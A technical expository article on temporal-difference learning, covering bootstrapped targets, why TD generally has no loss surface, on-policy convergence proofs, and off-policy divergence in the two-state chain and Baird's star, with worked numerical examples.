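# Temporal-difference learning as optimization against a target that moves with the learner

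## Learning a value function from its own predictions

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses rewards to learn how to act. A TD method estimates how much reward will follow a given situation, and it corrects each estimate toward the one it makes a step later. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) presented these methods as a subject in their own right and proved the first convergence theorem for them. In his opening example, a forecaster predicts each day of the week whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method immediately raises its predictions for days like Monday. A conventional method waits until Saturday and then compares every forecast with the actual weather.

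The earliest known program to learn a value function from its own predictions is Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which adjusted its evaluation of each board position toward its evaluation of the next. Samuel gave finished games no fixed score, so, as Sutton notes, an evaluation function that returns the same number for every position satisfies this training rule perfectly, because successive evaluations always agree. Samuel did see his program get worse during long runs of self-play. Later TD methods tie the estimates to observed rewards, which removes the constant solution, but part of every training target still comes from the learner's own estimates.

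### States, rewards and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps late counts for about 0.35. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state,

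V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

when the agent starts in s and follows the policy. Splitting off the first reward gives the Bellman equation,

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)],

so the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands.

TD learning uses this equation to correct its estimates. After observing a transition from s to s′ with reward r, it computes the target r + γV(s′) using its current estimate V(s′), subtracts the current V(s) to get the TD error δ, and adds αδ to V(s), where α is a small step size. For example, suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.1, V(s) = 2, V(s′) = 3, and the reward is 1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, the error is 1.7, and the new estimate is V(s) = 2.17. Using one estimate to build the target for another is called bootstrapping, and the version of TD learning that bootstraps after one step is called TD(0).

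A target made from an estimate can be wrong and still be better to learn from than the real outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game. A player reaches a position never seen before, moves to one that long experience has shown to lose 90% of the time, and then wins by luck. A method trained on outcomes credits the new position with the win. TD rates the new position as bad, which is the better conclusion from one game because the known position's evaluation averages over many games, whereas one outcome can be due to luck. Sutton grants that the argument fails if the route matters, for instance if the bad position always leads to victory when the player arrives from the new one.

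Sutton also compared TD(0) with regression on the outcomes, using a random walk over seven positions, A to G. Each walk starts at D, moves left or right with equal probability and stops at either end. The task is to estimate the probability of finishing at G from each inner position. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks and presented each set repeatedly until the weights settled. Of the seven settings he tried, TD(0) came closest to the true probabilities and regression did worst. Regression minimized the error on the ten training walks, while TD(0) converged to the predictions of the most likely random process behind them, which carry over better to new walks.

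### Features, data and the agents concerned

A table with one entry per state works for seven positions and fails for a video game. Larger problems need a function with adjustable weights θ. In linear approximation, each state has a fixed list of numbers φ(s), its features, and the estimate is the weighted sum V_θ(s) = φ(s)ᵀθ. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a nonlinear function and in effect learns its own features. The TD update becomes

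θ ← θ + αδ∇V_θ(s),

where ∇V_θ(s) is the gradient of the estimate at s with respect to the weights. For linear approximation it is simply φ(s).

When states share weights, updating the estimate at one state can also move its target. If the two states of the numerical example have features φ(s) = (1, 0) and φ(s′) = (1, 1), and the weights are (2, 1), the estimates are again 2 and 3. The same update changes the weights to (2.17, 1). This raises the estimate at s to 2.17, as before, but it also raises the estimate at s′ to 3.17, which moves the target from 3.7 to 3.853. The update closes only a hundredth of the gap between estimate and target, compared with a tenth in the table, because the target rises by 0.153 while the estimate rises by 0.17.

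Stability also depends on how the method gathers its transitions. On-policy training uses states in the proportions in which the evaluated policy visits them. Off-policy training uses other proportions, for instance because the data come from an older policy or a human player. Training can diverge when it combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which the field calls the deadly triad.

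The simplest task is estimating the values of a fixed policy. Q-learning looks for a good policy by estimating Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Its target is the reward plus γ times the largest Q-value in the next state. A deep Q-network (DQN) does this with a neural network. Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, classes Q-learning and DQN as value-based, and actor–critic methods as policy-based, along with REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly from observed returns.

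Dividing agents into value-based and policy-gradient methods doesn't quite separate those with a moving target from those without one. An actor–critic method trains a policy, the actor, alongside a value estimate, the critic, and the critic often bootstraps. For example, the critic in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) learns by m-step TD, where the target adds m observed rewards to an estimate from the critic itself. The target therefore changes as the critic learns, just as a DQN's does, so such a critic belongs with the value-based agents. Plain REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method that doesn't belong with them, because it has no critic.

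### A regression whose labels depend on the weights

A method that does not bootstrap waits until it has received all the rewards that follow a visit to state s. It then computes their discounted sum, the return G, and fits V_w(s) to G by least squares. The loss is ½ Σ d(s) E[(G − V_w(s))²], where d(s) is the share of training that state s receives. G depends on the environment and the policy, and the weights w appear only in the estimate V_w(s). Every gradient step therefore descends the same function, so a lower loss at step 100,000 than at step 100 means a better fit to the same target.

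With a bootstrapped target the weights appear twice. Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, keep the two appearances apart by giving the loss two arguments:

H(θ, w) = ½ Σ d(s) (E[r + γV_θ(s′)] − V_w(s))².

The weights θ produce the targets and the weights w produce the estimates. While θ stays fixed, the frozen-target loss H is an ordinary regression loss in w. A TD step, averaged over the data, starts with w = θ, takes one gradient step in w alone, and then copies the result back into θ. This changes the targets, so the next step uses a different loss.

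In the two-feature example, with all training on that one transition, the frozen-target loss starts at ½ × 1.7² = 1.445. The gradient step lowers it to 1.170. The reset then recomputes the target, which raises the loss at the same weights to 1.416 and undoes about nine-tenths of the improvement. The training loss that a DQN logs is also measured against a target that gets reset, so its rise or fall alone is weak evidence about progress on any one objective.

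Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, use the same construction and identify the term that TD leaves out. Setting both arguments equal gives H(w, w), the squared Bellman error, which could itself be used as a loss. By the chain rule, its gradient includes the effect of the weights on the target, a term in γ∇V(s′). TD drops that term and treats the target as a constant, which is why its update is called a semi-gradient update. Descending the full gradient is a different algorithm and can converge to different values. Other algorithms keep the target fixed for longer. They either take many steps in w before copying the weights into a delayed set, called a target network, or minimize H completely before each copy, which is called fitted iteration. Asadi and colleagues observe that if TD or either of these variants converges, it must do so at weights θ* where ∇_w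 H(θ*, θ*) = 0. Such weights are a TD fixed point, where a gradient step toward the targets they produce, with those targets held constant, leaves the weights unchanged.

Sutton presented TD in 1988 as a form of gradient descent. He started from a fixed loss, the squared difference between each prediction and the true expected outcome, took its gradient, and then replaced the unknown expected outcome with the next prediction. After this substitution, the steps no longer follow the gradient of that loss, and Sutton wrote only of "an approximation to" the direction of steepest descent. He had also noticed a narrower form of the moving-target problem. If the weights change between two successive predictions, part of the difference between the predictions comes from the weight change rather than from new observations, and he warned that this could cause instability in extreme cases. He therefore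 computed both predictions with the same weights. This removes the effect of the weight change from each TD error, but the next error is still computed against a new target.

### The symmetry test

None of this yet proves that TD lacks a loss, because a function very different from H might have a slope that matches the TD update everywhere. A loss surface for the expected update g(θ) is a single fixed function L of the weights such that g(θ) = −∇L(θ) at every θ.

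A smooth L exists exactly when the matrix of derivatives of g is continuous and symmetric at every θ. If L exists, the derivative of the i-th component of g with respect to the j-th weight is minus a second derivative of L, and the order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function, so the matrix is symmetric. Conversely, when these conditions hold, integrating −g from the origin to θ gives the same value along every path, and that value is L(θ). Without symmetry, L would have to decrease overall around some closed loop in weight space, which is impossible because the loop ends at the same weights where it began.

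*Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) applies the test to a single linear TD(0) update, δφ(s). It assumes that this update is the gradient of some function and derives a contradiction. The derivative of the update's component i with respect to weight j is φᵢ(s)(γφⱼ(s′) − φⱼ(s)), and swapping i and j changes this value unless the two feature vectors are proportional. For the features (1, 0) and (1, 1) above, one off-diagonal entry is 0.9 and the other is 0.

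That result covers a single transition, but learning over many steps follows the average over all transitions, where asymmetries can cancel. Asadi and colleagues report in a footnote, citing earlier work, that no function of a single argument can have the TD update as its gradient. This would be too strong as a claim about every average update. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, correctly make the weaker claim that the matrix is non-symmetric in some cases.

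For linear features the average can be written out. A transition from s to s′ contributes (r + γφ(s′)ᵀθ − φ(s)ᵀθ)φ(s). Weighting each state by d(s) and each next state by its probability, and collecting the terms that contain θ, gives

g(θ) = b − Aθ, with A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ and b = ΦᵀDR.

Φ is the table of features, with one row φ(s)ᵀ per state. P holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the evaluated policy, I is the identity matrix, and R lists the expected immediate rewards. D is a diagonal matrix of the training shares d(s). In the matrix A, read from right to left, Φ turns weights into values, I − γP subtracts the discounted expected next value from each value, D weights the result by how often each state appears in training, and Φᵀ converts it back into changes in the weights. In off-policy training, P comes from the policy under evaluation and D from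 the policy that collected the data, which is how *Revisiting a Design Choice in Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) sets up the problem.

The matrix of derivatives of g is −A, so linear TD performs gradient descent on some loss function exactly when A is symmetric. If A is invertible, the only fixed point is θ* = A⁻¹b.

Sutton's random walk shows that starting positions can determine whether TD has a loss surface. The walk has one weight per inner position and no discounting, so Φ is the identity, γ is 1, and P covers only moves among the inner positions. Let the matrix D hold the expected visits per walk. Walks that start at position D visit positions B to F on average 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 times. The entry of A that links B to C is then −½ × 1 = −0.5, and the entry that links C to B is −½ × 2 = −1. A is not symmetric, so the experiment that made the case for TD had no loss surface.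 If half of the walks start at B and half at F instead, the rewards, features, moves and final answer stay the same, but each inner position receives one visit per walk on average. Both entries become −0.5, A is symmetric, and L(θ) = ½θᵀAθ − bᵀθ is a loss surface.

### Whether the fixed point attracts

Sutton's theorem covers both versions of the walk. It applies when the process eventually terminates, the states' feature vectors are linearly independent, and training uses the walks as they occur. The predictions of linear TD(0) then converge in expected value to the true ones for any distribution of starting positions and any small enough step size. In the proof, the standard lemma on positive definite matrices did not apply because Sutton's version of D(I − γP) is not symmetric, so he added the matrix to its transpose and applied the lemma to the sum.

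Let e = θ − θ* be the distance from the fixed point. One average update turns e into (I − αA)e, and with a small enough α, repeated updates shrink e to zero exactly when every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. This condition doesn't require A to be symmetric, so TD can converge even when no loss surface exists. Both the symmetry of A and the signs of those real parts depend on D, so a change in the training data can alter whether a loss surface exists or whether TD converges. Asadi and colleagues point out that TD can diverge even when every state offers just one action.

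Problems with a single weight show most plainly how the two conditions differ. Any continuous function of one variable has an antiderivative, so a one-weight update always has a loss surface, whether the approximator is linear or nonlinear and whatever the data. In the linear case, A is a number a, and the surface is the parabola ½aθ² − bθ. If a is positive, the parabola opens upward and TD converges to its minimum. If a is negative, the parabola opens downward and the fixed point is its maximum, so TD lowers the loss at every step while the weight grows without limit.

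## A three-state cycle: no loss surface, yet learning converges

With a single weight, learning always has a loss surface but may not converge, while with three weights it can converge without a loss surface. Suppose an agent goes round three states in a fixed order, 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. It receives a reward of 1 on each move from state 3 to state 1 and nothing on the other moves, and γ is 0.9. The estimates sit in a table with one weight per state, and training samples the three states at random in equal proportions, matching how often the agent visits them. The Bellman equations are V₁ = 0.9V₂, V₂ = 0.9V₃ and V₃ = 1 + 0.9V₁, so the true values are about 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69.

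The expected update has three components:

g₁ = (0.9θ₂ − θ₁)/3, g₂ = (0.9θ₃ − θ₂)/3, g₃ = (1 + 0.9θ₁ − θ₃)/3.

In the notation of the previous section, A = (I − 0.9P)/3. The entry in row 1, column 2 is −0.3, because the target for state 1 contains the estimate for state 2. The entry in row 2, column 1 is 0, because the target for state 2 contains only the estimate for state 3. A is therefore not symmetric, so no loss surface exists.

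A walk around a square shows the contradiction. With θ₃ fixed, the walk raises θ₂ by 1, raises θ₁ by 1, lowers θ₂ by 1 and lowers θ₁ by 1. The work done around this loop is the sum, over the four sides, of the distance travelled times the component of the update in the direction of travel. The two sides where θ₂ changes cancel because g₂ does not depend on θ₁. The other two sides add up to 0.3 because g₁ is 0.3 larger on the side where θ₂ is 1 larger. Any other loop in this plane gives 0.3 per unit of enclosed area, with a sign that depends on the direction of travel. On a loss surface the total would be 0, because the walk ends where it started.

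TD converges on this problem anyway, because the eigenvalues of A, 0.033 and 0.483 ± 0.260i, all have positive real parts. The real eigenvalue governs an error shared equally by all three states. The complex pair governs the differences between the states' errors, and its imaginary part makes those differences rotate. An error at state 3 spreads to state 2, then to state 1, then back to state 3, so the weights spiral in to the true values. With a step size of 0.1, one full turn takes about 230 average updates, during which the differences shrink by a factor of about 80,000, while the shared error shrinks only to 46% of its initial size.

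### What the negative result covers

Papers on TD usually cite Barnard (1993) for the claim that TD has no loss function, and many state it without conditions. Barnard's result, which rests on the symmetry test, shows only that a linear TD(0) update is not in general the gradient of any function. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the qualification, citing Barnard when it says that the TD loss has no proper gradient field "except in some particular cases".

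Besides problems with a single weight, the main exception is a reversible chain, in which every transition is as frequent in the long run as its reverse. The three-state cycle is about as far from reversible as a chain can be, since a third of all moves go from 1 to 2 and none go from 2 to 1.

### Why on-policy linear TD converges

The eigenvalues establish convergence only for this cycle. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved more generally that the weights converge with probability one for any linearly independent features, however few, provided that training is on-policy. Most earlier proofs, including Sutton's, needed as many weights as states. Dayan had treated general linear features but had shown only that the weights converge on average.

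Their proof measures every function on the states by a particular yardstick. Let π(s) be the share of time that the policy spends in state s over a long run, which is called the stationary distribution, and let

‖V‖² = Σ π(s)V(s)².

The first step shows that averaging over next states never increases this size. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so (PV)(s)² ≤ Σ P(s, s′)V(s′)². Weighting this inequality by π(s) and summing over s gives each V(s′)² on the right-hand side the weight Σ π(s)P(s, s′), the share of moves that end in s′. In the stationary distribution that share is π(s′), so ‖PV‖ ≤ ‖V‖. This step needs on-policy data. With other training shares, a state could be rare in the data but be the destination of many moves, and the inequality could fail.

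The Bellman operator T maps any estimate V to its targets, TV = R + γPV. For two estimates V and U, the rewards cancel, so TV − TU = γP(V − U). By the first step, ‖TV − TU‖ ≤ γ‖V − U‖, so applying T leaves any two estimates at most γ times as far apart as before.

The features may not be able to represent the targets exactly. Let Π be the projection that maps each function to the nearest representable one, measuring distance in the same norm. A function, its projection and the difference between them form a right triangle with the function as hypotenuse, so the projection is never longer than the function. Therefore ΠT also contracts by γ and has exactly one fixed point, ΠTV = V. The weights θ* of this V are called the TD fixed point.

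The last step concerns direction. Let e = θ − θ* be the error in the weights and x = Φe the corresponding error in the values. Multiplying out gives

eᵀAe = ‖x‖² − γ Σ π(s)x(s)(Px)(s).

The sum is at most ‖x‖ · ‖Px‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and that product is at most ‖x‖² by the first step. Hence eᵀAe ≥ (1 − γ)‖x‖², which is positive whenever e is not zero. This makes A positive definite, so all its eigenvalues have positive real parts, whether or not it is symmetric. The update −Ae may not point directly at θ*, but it always has a component in that direction.

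To extend this result from the average update to updates from single transitions, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy use a standard theorem on noisy iterations, which requires step sizes that shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Their journal proof also assumes that the chain has no fixed period, which excludes the three-state cycle because it repeats every three steps. In a shorter account of the proof, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, they note that the algorithm also converges when training draws states independently from the stationary distribution, as it does in the example. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved that on-policy TD converges even without linearly independent features.

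### How good the fixed point is

With one weight per state, the fixed point is the true value function. With fewer weights, TD converges to a compromise, which usually differs from the representable function closest to V. The same two properties of the proof bound the difference. The fixed point V* = ΠTV* and the projected truth ΠV = ΠTV are at most γ‖V* − V‖ apart. The distance from ΠV to V is at right angles to that gap, so

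‖V* − V‖² ≤ γ²‖V* − V‖² + ‖ΠV − V‖²,

and therefore

‖V* − V‖ ≤ ‖ΠV − V‖ / √(1 − γ²).

TD's error is at most 2.3 times that of the best linear fit at γ = 0.9, and at most 7.1 times at γ = 0.99. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy first derived the looser factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 and 100 for the same discounts. In a footnote, they credit V. Papavassiliou with the improvement.

The three-state cycle shows how much a poor choice of features can increase the error of the TD solution. Suppose a single feature, equal to 1 in states 1 and 2 and 0 in state 3, replaces the table. The best fit sets the weight to 3.15, halfway between the true values of the first two states, but the TD fixed point is a weight of 0. The estimate at state 3 is always 0, so the target for state 2 is 0, which pulls down the estimate at state 2 and, with it, the estimate at state 1. The reward arrives on leaving state 3, where the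 feature is 0, so it never changes the weight. Under the error measure used in the proof, the TD solution has an error of 3.35 and the best fit has an error of 2.13. The ratio is 1.57, well inside the bound.

This problem has one weight, so it also has a loss surface, a parabola with its minimum at 0. TD descends to that minimum, where the estimated value of every state is 0. A loss surface can therefore exist without its minimum being a good estimate.

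The gap can be larger. In *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning*, Bertsekas studied TD(λ), where λ = 0 is the one-step method and λ = 1 corresponds to regression on complete returns. In his example, the solution is the best least-squares fit at λ = 1 and gets steadily worse as λ falls toward 0, in some cases becoming very poor. The 1997 bound for general λ is also tightest at λ = 1 and loosens as λ falls.

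### Reversible chains

If the chain is reversible, meaning that π(s)P(s, s′) = π(s′)P(s′, s) for every pair of states, TD has a loss surface that measures error against the true values. A random walk on an undirected graph is reversible. In the version of Sutton's walk that starts at B or F, moves between neighbouring positions balance in the same way.

The loss combines two measures of the error f = V_θ − V. One is ‖f‖², the average squared error. The other is the Dirichlet form,

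‖f‖²_Dir = ½ Σ π(s)P(s, s′)(f(s′) − f(s))²,

which is half the average squared change in f over one transition. It is zero when every state has the same error. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved that the expected TD update on a reversible chain is exactly the negative gradient of

½[(1 − γ)‖f‖² + γ‖f‖²_Dir].

The proof accounts for the term that a semi-gradient update leaves out. The gradient of this loss contains two kinds of product: the slope of the estimate at the current state times the error at the next state, and the slope at the next state times the error at the current state. TD computes only the first kind. On a reversible chain, the transitions s → s′ and s′ → s are equally frequent, so both kinds have the same average, and the factor ½ cancels the resulting factor of 2. The proof does not assume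 linearity, so the theorem also holds for neural networks, although descent may then end in a local minimum.

Ollivier acknowledges that the condition is restrictive. The agent must be able to undo every move, and whether a policy is reversible depends on the environment as well as the policy. He sees the result as applying mainly to navigation problems in which the agent chooses directly among neighbouring states. Games in which a piece is captured or a ball is lost do not meet the condition. Reversibility also helps with off-policy data. In *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025) proved convergence for discount factors below a limit that falls as the target and behaviour policies become more different.

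### Splitting a gradient

For linear features, Liu and Olshevsky extended Ollivier's observation to non-reversible chains. Given a symmetric matrix S, they call a linear map B(θ − a) a gradient splitting of the quadratic (θ − a)ᵀS(θ − a) when B + Bᵀ = 2S. The map and half the gradient of the quadratic have the same component along the line from θ to the minimum a, so they can differ only in directions perpendicular to that line.

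On-policy TD is a splitting of the quadratic

f(θ) = (1 − γ)‖V_θ − V_θ*‖² + γ‖V_θ − V_θ*‖²_Dir,

which has Ollivier's form, with the true values replaced by the TD fixed point. The consequence is an exact identity for progress toward the solution:

(θ* − θ)ᵀg(θ) = f(θ).

The 1997 proof showed only that the left side is at least the first term of f. This bound omits the Dirichlet term, which represents additional progress.

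In the three-state cycle, the symmetric matrix S has 1/3 in each diagonal entry and −0.15 everywhere else. This is the matrix A of a different agent, one that tosses a coin at each state to decide which way to move round the triangle. That agent's chain is reversible, so its TD updates descend a true loss. The TD updates of the agent that always moves the same way have the same pull toward their fixed point, plus a rotation. The rotation rules out a loss surface, but at any given point it does not change how fast the updates approach the fixed point.

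The identity also explains the two speeds of the spiral. If every estimate in the cycle is too high by 1, the Dirichlet term is zero, f is 0.1 and the squared distance is 3. If one estimate is too high by 1, another is too low by 1 and the third is correct, f is 0.967 and the squared distance is 2. Per unit of squared distance, differences between the errors shrink 14.5 times faster than a shared error. Raising γ to 0.99 slows the correction of a shared error tenfold, but slightly raises the rate for differences, from 0.483 to 0.498.

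Liu and Olshevsky use this to prove a better bound. Comparable bounds on the error after T steps grew in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). For the part of the error that differs between states, their identity gives a bound that stays finite as γ approaches 1. The growth is unavoidable for the part shared by all states, because the average value equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ, and that division magnifies any mistake in the estimated reward. They therefore propose estimating the average reward separately and shifting all the values to match. The shared part doesn't affect choices between states, since it adds the same constant to every value.

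### Distance as a Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls along every trajectory of a system until it reaches its resting point, whether or not the system moves along the quantity's gradient. For on-policy linear TD, the squared distance ‖θ − θ*‖² is one. An average update with step size α changes it by

−2αf(θ) + α²‖g(θ)‖².

The first term is negative everywhere except at θ*, and it dominates when α is small enough, which in the cycle means below about 3.2. Updates from single transitions add noise, so the distance falls only on average. Chen and Maguluri (2026) survey bounds of this kind for TD and Q-learning in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*. In their setting, with a constant step size, the bound on the expected squared error shrinks geometrically toward a floor proportional to the step size, and a suitable decreasing step size removes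 the floor. They note that constructing a suitable Lyapunov function is notoriously difficult. Linear on-policy TD is an easy case because the squared distance to θ* works.

A Lyapunov function can replace a loss in proving that learning converges rather than circling forever. It can't be used to measure how far a run still has to go, because computing ‖θ − θ*‖² requires θ*, which the run is meant to find. The quadratic f has the same defect, except on a reversible chain with linear features. There A is symmetric, and f equals θᵀAθ − 2bᵀθ plus a constant, which can be estimated from observed transitions without knowing θ*. On other chains, a term containing Aᵀθ* remains. Ollivier meets the same obstacle with the true value function, where estimating the missing term would require sampling transitions backward, from a state to the states that led to it.

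When A is positive definite, the squared length of the average update, ‖b − Aθ‖², also falls under small steps, and it can be measured without knowing the solution. But it is a poor guide to the remaining distance to the fixed point. For example, if all weights in the cycle start at 0, the squared length of the update is 0.111 and the frozen-target loss is 0.167 whether the rewards for leaving states 1, 2 and 3 are (0.577, 0.577, 0.577) or (0.707, −0.707, 0). The squared distance to the fixed point is 100 with the first set of rewards and 0.37 with the second.

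## A two-state chain and Baird's star: off-policy learning that diverges

The convergence proof for on-policy linear TD requires each state to appear in training as often as the evaluated policy visits it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used a chain of two states to show that the estimates can diverge otherwise. State s₁ always leads to s₂. From s₂ the process ends with probability ε and otherwise stays in s₂. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The single feature is 1 in s₁ and 2 in s₂, so a weight θ gives the estimates θ and 2θ, and both are exactly correct when θ = 0.

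Suppose ε is 0, γ is 0.9, each state receives half of the training, and θ starts at 10. At s₁ the estimate is 10 and the target is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the push on θ is +8. At s₂ the estimate is 20 and the target is again 18, so the error of −2 is multiplied by the feature value of 2 to give a push of −4. The average push is +2, and a step size of 0.1 moves θ to 10.2. Each push is proportional to θ, so θ grows by 2% with each average update and doubles every 35 updates, and a smaller step size only slows this growth.

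For other values of γ and ε, the matrix A is the single number

A = ½[5 − γ(6 − 4ε)].

It is negative when γ exceeds 5/(6 − 4ε), which is 5/6 if the process never ends.

Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, built a complete decision problem around the case ε = 0. The agent can move left to s₁ or right to s₂ from either state. The evaluated policy always moves right, while the policy that collects the data chooses left or right with equal probability. To correct for the difference, TD multiplies each update by the importance sampling ratio ρ, the probability of the chosen action under the evaluated policy divided by its probability under the data-collecting policy. ρ is 2 for a right move, which doubles the update, and 0 for a left move, which cancels it. The ratio corrects the targets but not how often each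 state appears in training, and the weight still grows by 2% per step on average.

On-policy data prevent this because an agent that enters a state must also leave it by a move that produces an update. As Sutton and colleagues explain, if the next state has an equal or lower estimate, the update reduces the weight. If the next state has a higher estimate, a larger reduction must follow later. The coin-tossing agent often leaves s₂ by moving left, which produces no update.

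With ε = 0.1, the same chain can be trained on-policy in complete episodes. An episode that starts in s₁ visits it once and s₂ ten times on average, so s₁ gets 1/11 of the training and s₂ gets 10/11. A is then 0.62, and each average update shrinks the weight by 6.2%. Sampling the two states equally still makes the weight grow, by 0.2% per update. The weight shrinks only if s₁ gets less than about 49% of the training, so equal sampling is just over the limit. With ε = 0, the limit is a third.

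Off-policy data can also speed up learning. When nearly all the training is on s₂, the weight shrinks by almost 7.6% per update, faster than it does with on-policy training.

### A loss surface that peaks at the correct answer

Because the chain has only one weight, it has a loss surface. For ε = 0, γ = 0.9 and equal sampling, the surface is the parabola L(θ) = −0.1θ², which has its maximum at the correct answer, θ = 0.

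The frozen-target loss, by contrast, rises over a full update. At θ = 10 it is 17. One gradient step lowers it to 16.65, but copying the new weight into the targets raises it to 17.69. Measured after each copy, the loss grows by 4% per update. A rising training loss is therefore a correct sign of divergence here, whereas the function that TD actually descends gives no sign of it.

### The target force and the optimization force

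Asadi and colleagues explain the divergence by splitting the gradient of the frozen-target loss into two parts. For linear features,

∇_w H(θ, w) = M_w w − M_θ θ − ΦᵀDR, with M_w = ΦᵀDΦ and M_θ = γΦᵀDPΦ.

The matrix M_w measures the optimization force, the paper's name for how strongly the loss pulls w toward the current targets. M_θ measures the target force, its name for how far a change in θ moves the targets. The matrix A is M_w − M_θ.

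On the chain with ε = 0 and γ = 0.9, an update at s₁ has an optimization force of 1 and a target force of 1.8. Raising the estimate at s₁ by 1 raises its target by 1.8, so training at s₁ alone never closes the gap between them. At s₂ the forces are 4 and 3.6, so training there alone converges. When both states are sampled equally, the total forces are 5 and 5.4, up to a common factor of ½. The target force is larger, so training diverges.

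Convergence requires the optimization force to be larger than the target force. Asadi and colleagues write this condition backwards in two places. They require the target force at s₁ to be larger than the optimization force, and they later describe helpful off-policy data as making H more sensitive to θ than to w. Their algebra is correct, though, and gives γ(6 − 4ε)/5 < 1, the same threshold as above.

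With several weights, the forces are matrices and harder to compare. Asadi and colleagues prove convergence whenever F_θ < F_w, where F_w is a lower bound on the curvature of H in w and F_θ bounds how much a change in θ can alter the gradient. The theorem allows losses other than squared error and any number of gradient steps between target updates, and it doesn't restrict where the data come from. They conclude that TD is sound in a much broader setting than earlier work had shown.

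However, the condition also excludes some easy problems. Suppose an agent moves at every step to one state with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1, regardless of its current state. With a table, on-policy data and γ = 0.9, TD converges, but the condition fails because F_θ is 0.74 and F_w is only 0.1. The theorem compares the target force in its strongest direction with the optimization force in its weakest direction, and here those directions differ. The theorem also requires H to be strongly convex in w, which it is not for ordinary neural networks. Asadi and colleagues list extending the theorem to that case as an open question.

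### Baird's star

In 1995 Leemon Baird published a larger counterexample, now known as Baird's star. Its usual form has six outer states and one central state. One action takes the agent to an outer state chosen at random, and the other takes it to the centre. The evaluated policy always goes to the centre. The policy that collects the data goes there one time in seven, so it visits all seven states equally often. All rewards are 0, and γ is 0.99.

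The approximator has eight weights. The estimate for outer state i is 2wᵢ + w₈, and the estimate for the centre is w₇ + 2w₈. Setting all the weights to 0 gives the true values, as do many other settings, because there are more weights than states. The seven feature vectors are linearly independent, so the weights can represent any value function on these states. Sutton's 1988 theorem still does not apply, because the training is off-policy.

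Let every weight start at 1 except w₇, which starts at 10. Each outer estimate is then 3 and the central estimate is 12, so the outer states have a target of 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Updates at the six outer states raise w₈, which counts double at the centre, so the target rises too. Only an update at the centre lowers w₈, and the error there is just 1% of the centre's estimate because the target is 99% of that same estimate. With a step size of 0.01, the average updates move the weights as follows.

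| Average updates | w₁ to w₆ | w₇ | w₈ | Outer estimates | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 17 | 29 |
| 500 | 27 | 9.5 | 77 | 130 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 114 | 6.9 | 335 | 564 | 677 |

Later on, the estimates double about every 290 updates. Each update averages over all transitions, so sampling noise doesn't cause the divergence. Neither does a search for better actions, because the evaluated policy stays fixed throughout.

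Unlike the two-state chain, the star has no loss surface, because A is not symmetric. Raising w₈ by 1 increases the expected update to w₁ by 0.28, while raising w₁ by 1 decreases the expected update to w₈ by 0.286, so the two corresponding entries of A have opposite signs. The lack of a loss surface does not explain the instability, since A is also asymmetric at γ = 0.8, and the estimates diverge only when γ exceeds 15/17, or about 0.88.

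On-policy data would stop the divergence. The evaluated policy reaches the centre after one step and stays there, so in the long run all the training is at the centre. From the same starting weights, the central estimate then shrinks to 0, the correct value. The outer estimates end at −1.8 because they share w₈ with the centre but are not trained themselves. The guarantee for on-policy TD weights each state's error by how often the policy visits it, and the policy almost never visits the six outer states.

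### The deadly triad

Both examples combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which together are called the deadly triad. Removing any one of them from the two-state chain makes learning converge, for a different reason in each case.

In a table, s₁ and s₂ have separate weights, and the error in any target is at most γ times the largest error among the current estimates. Small updates therefore reduce the largest error as long as every state keeps receiving them, and the training shares affect only how fast this happens. From the estimates 10 and 20, the estimate for s₁ first rises toward 18 while that for s₂ slowly falls. The squared distance from the correct answer grows during this phase. Once the estimate for s₁ has reached its target, both decline to 0. The shared feature prevents this recovery because it keeps the two estimates in the ratio 1 to 2, where the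 average update is always upward.

Without bootstrapping, the targets are complete returns, which all equal 0 on this chain. The target force disappears and A becomes M_w, which is 2.5 with equal sampling. The weight shrinks by 25% per update, and the loss is an ordinary squared error with its minimum at the correct answer. This works for any training shares, but off-policy returns can be very noisy because the learner must multiply the ratios ρ for all later actions to make a return match the evaluated policy. With the coin-tossing agent, ten right moves in a row give a factor of 1,024.

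Without off-policy data, the learner makes enough updates at s₂ to outweigh those at s₁.

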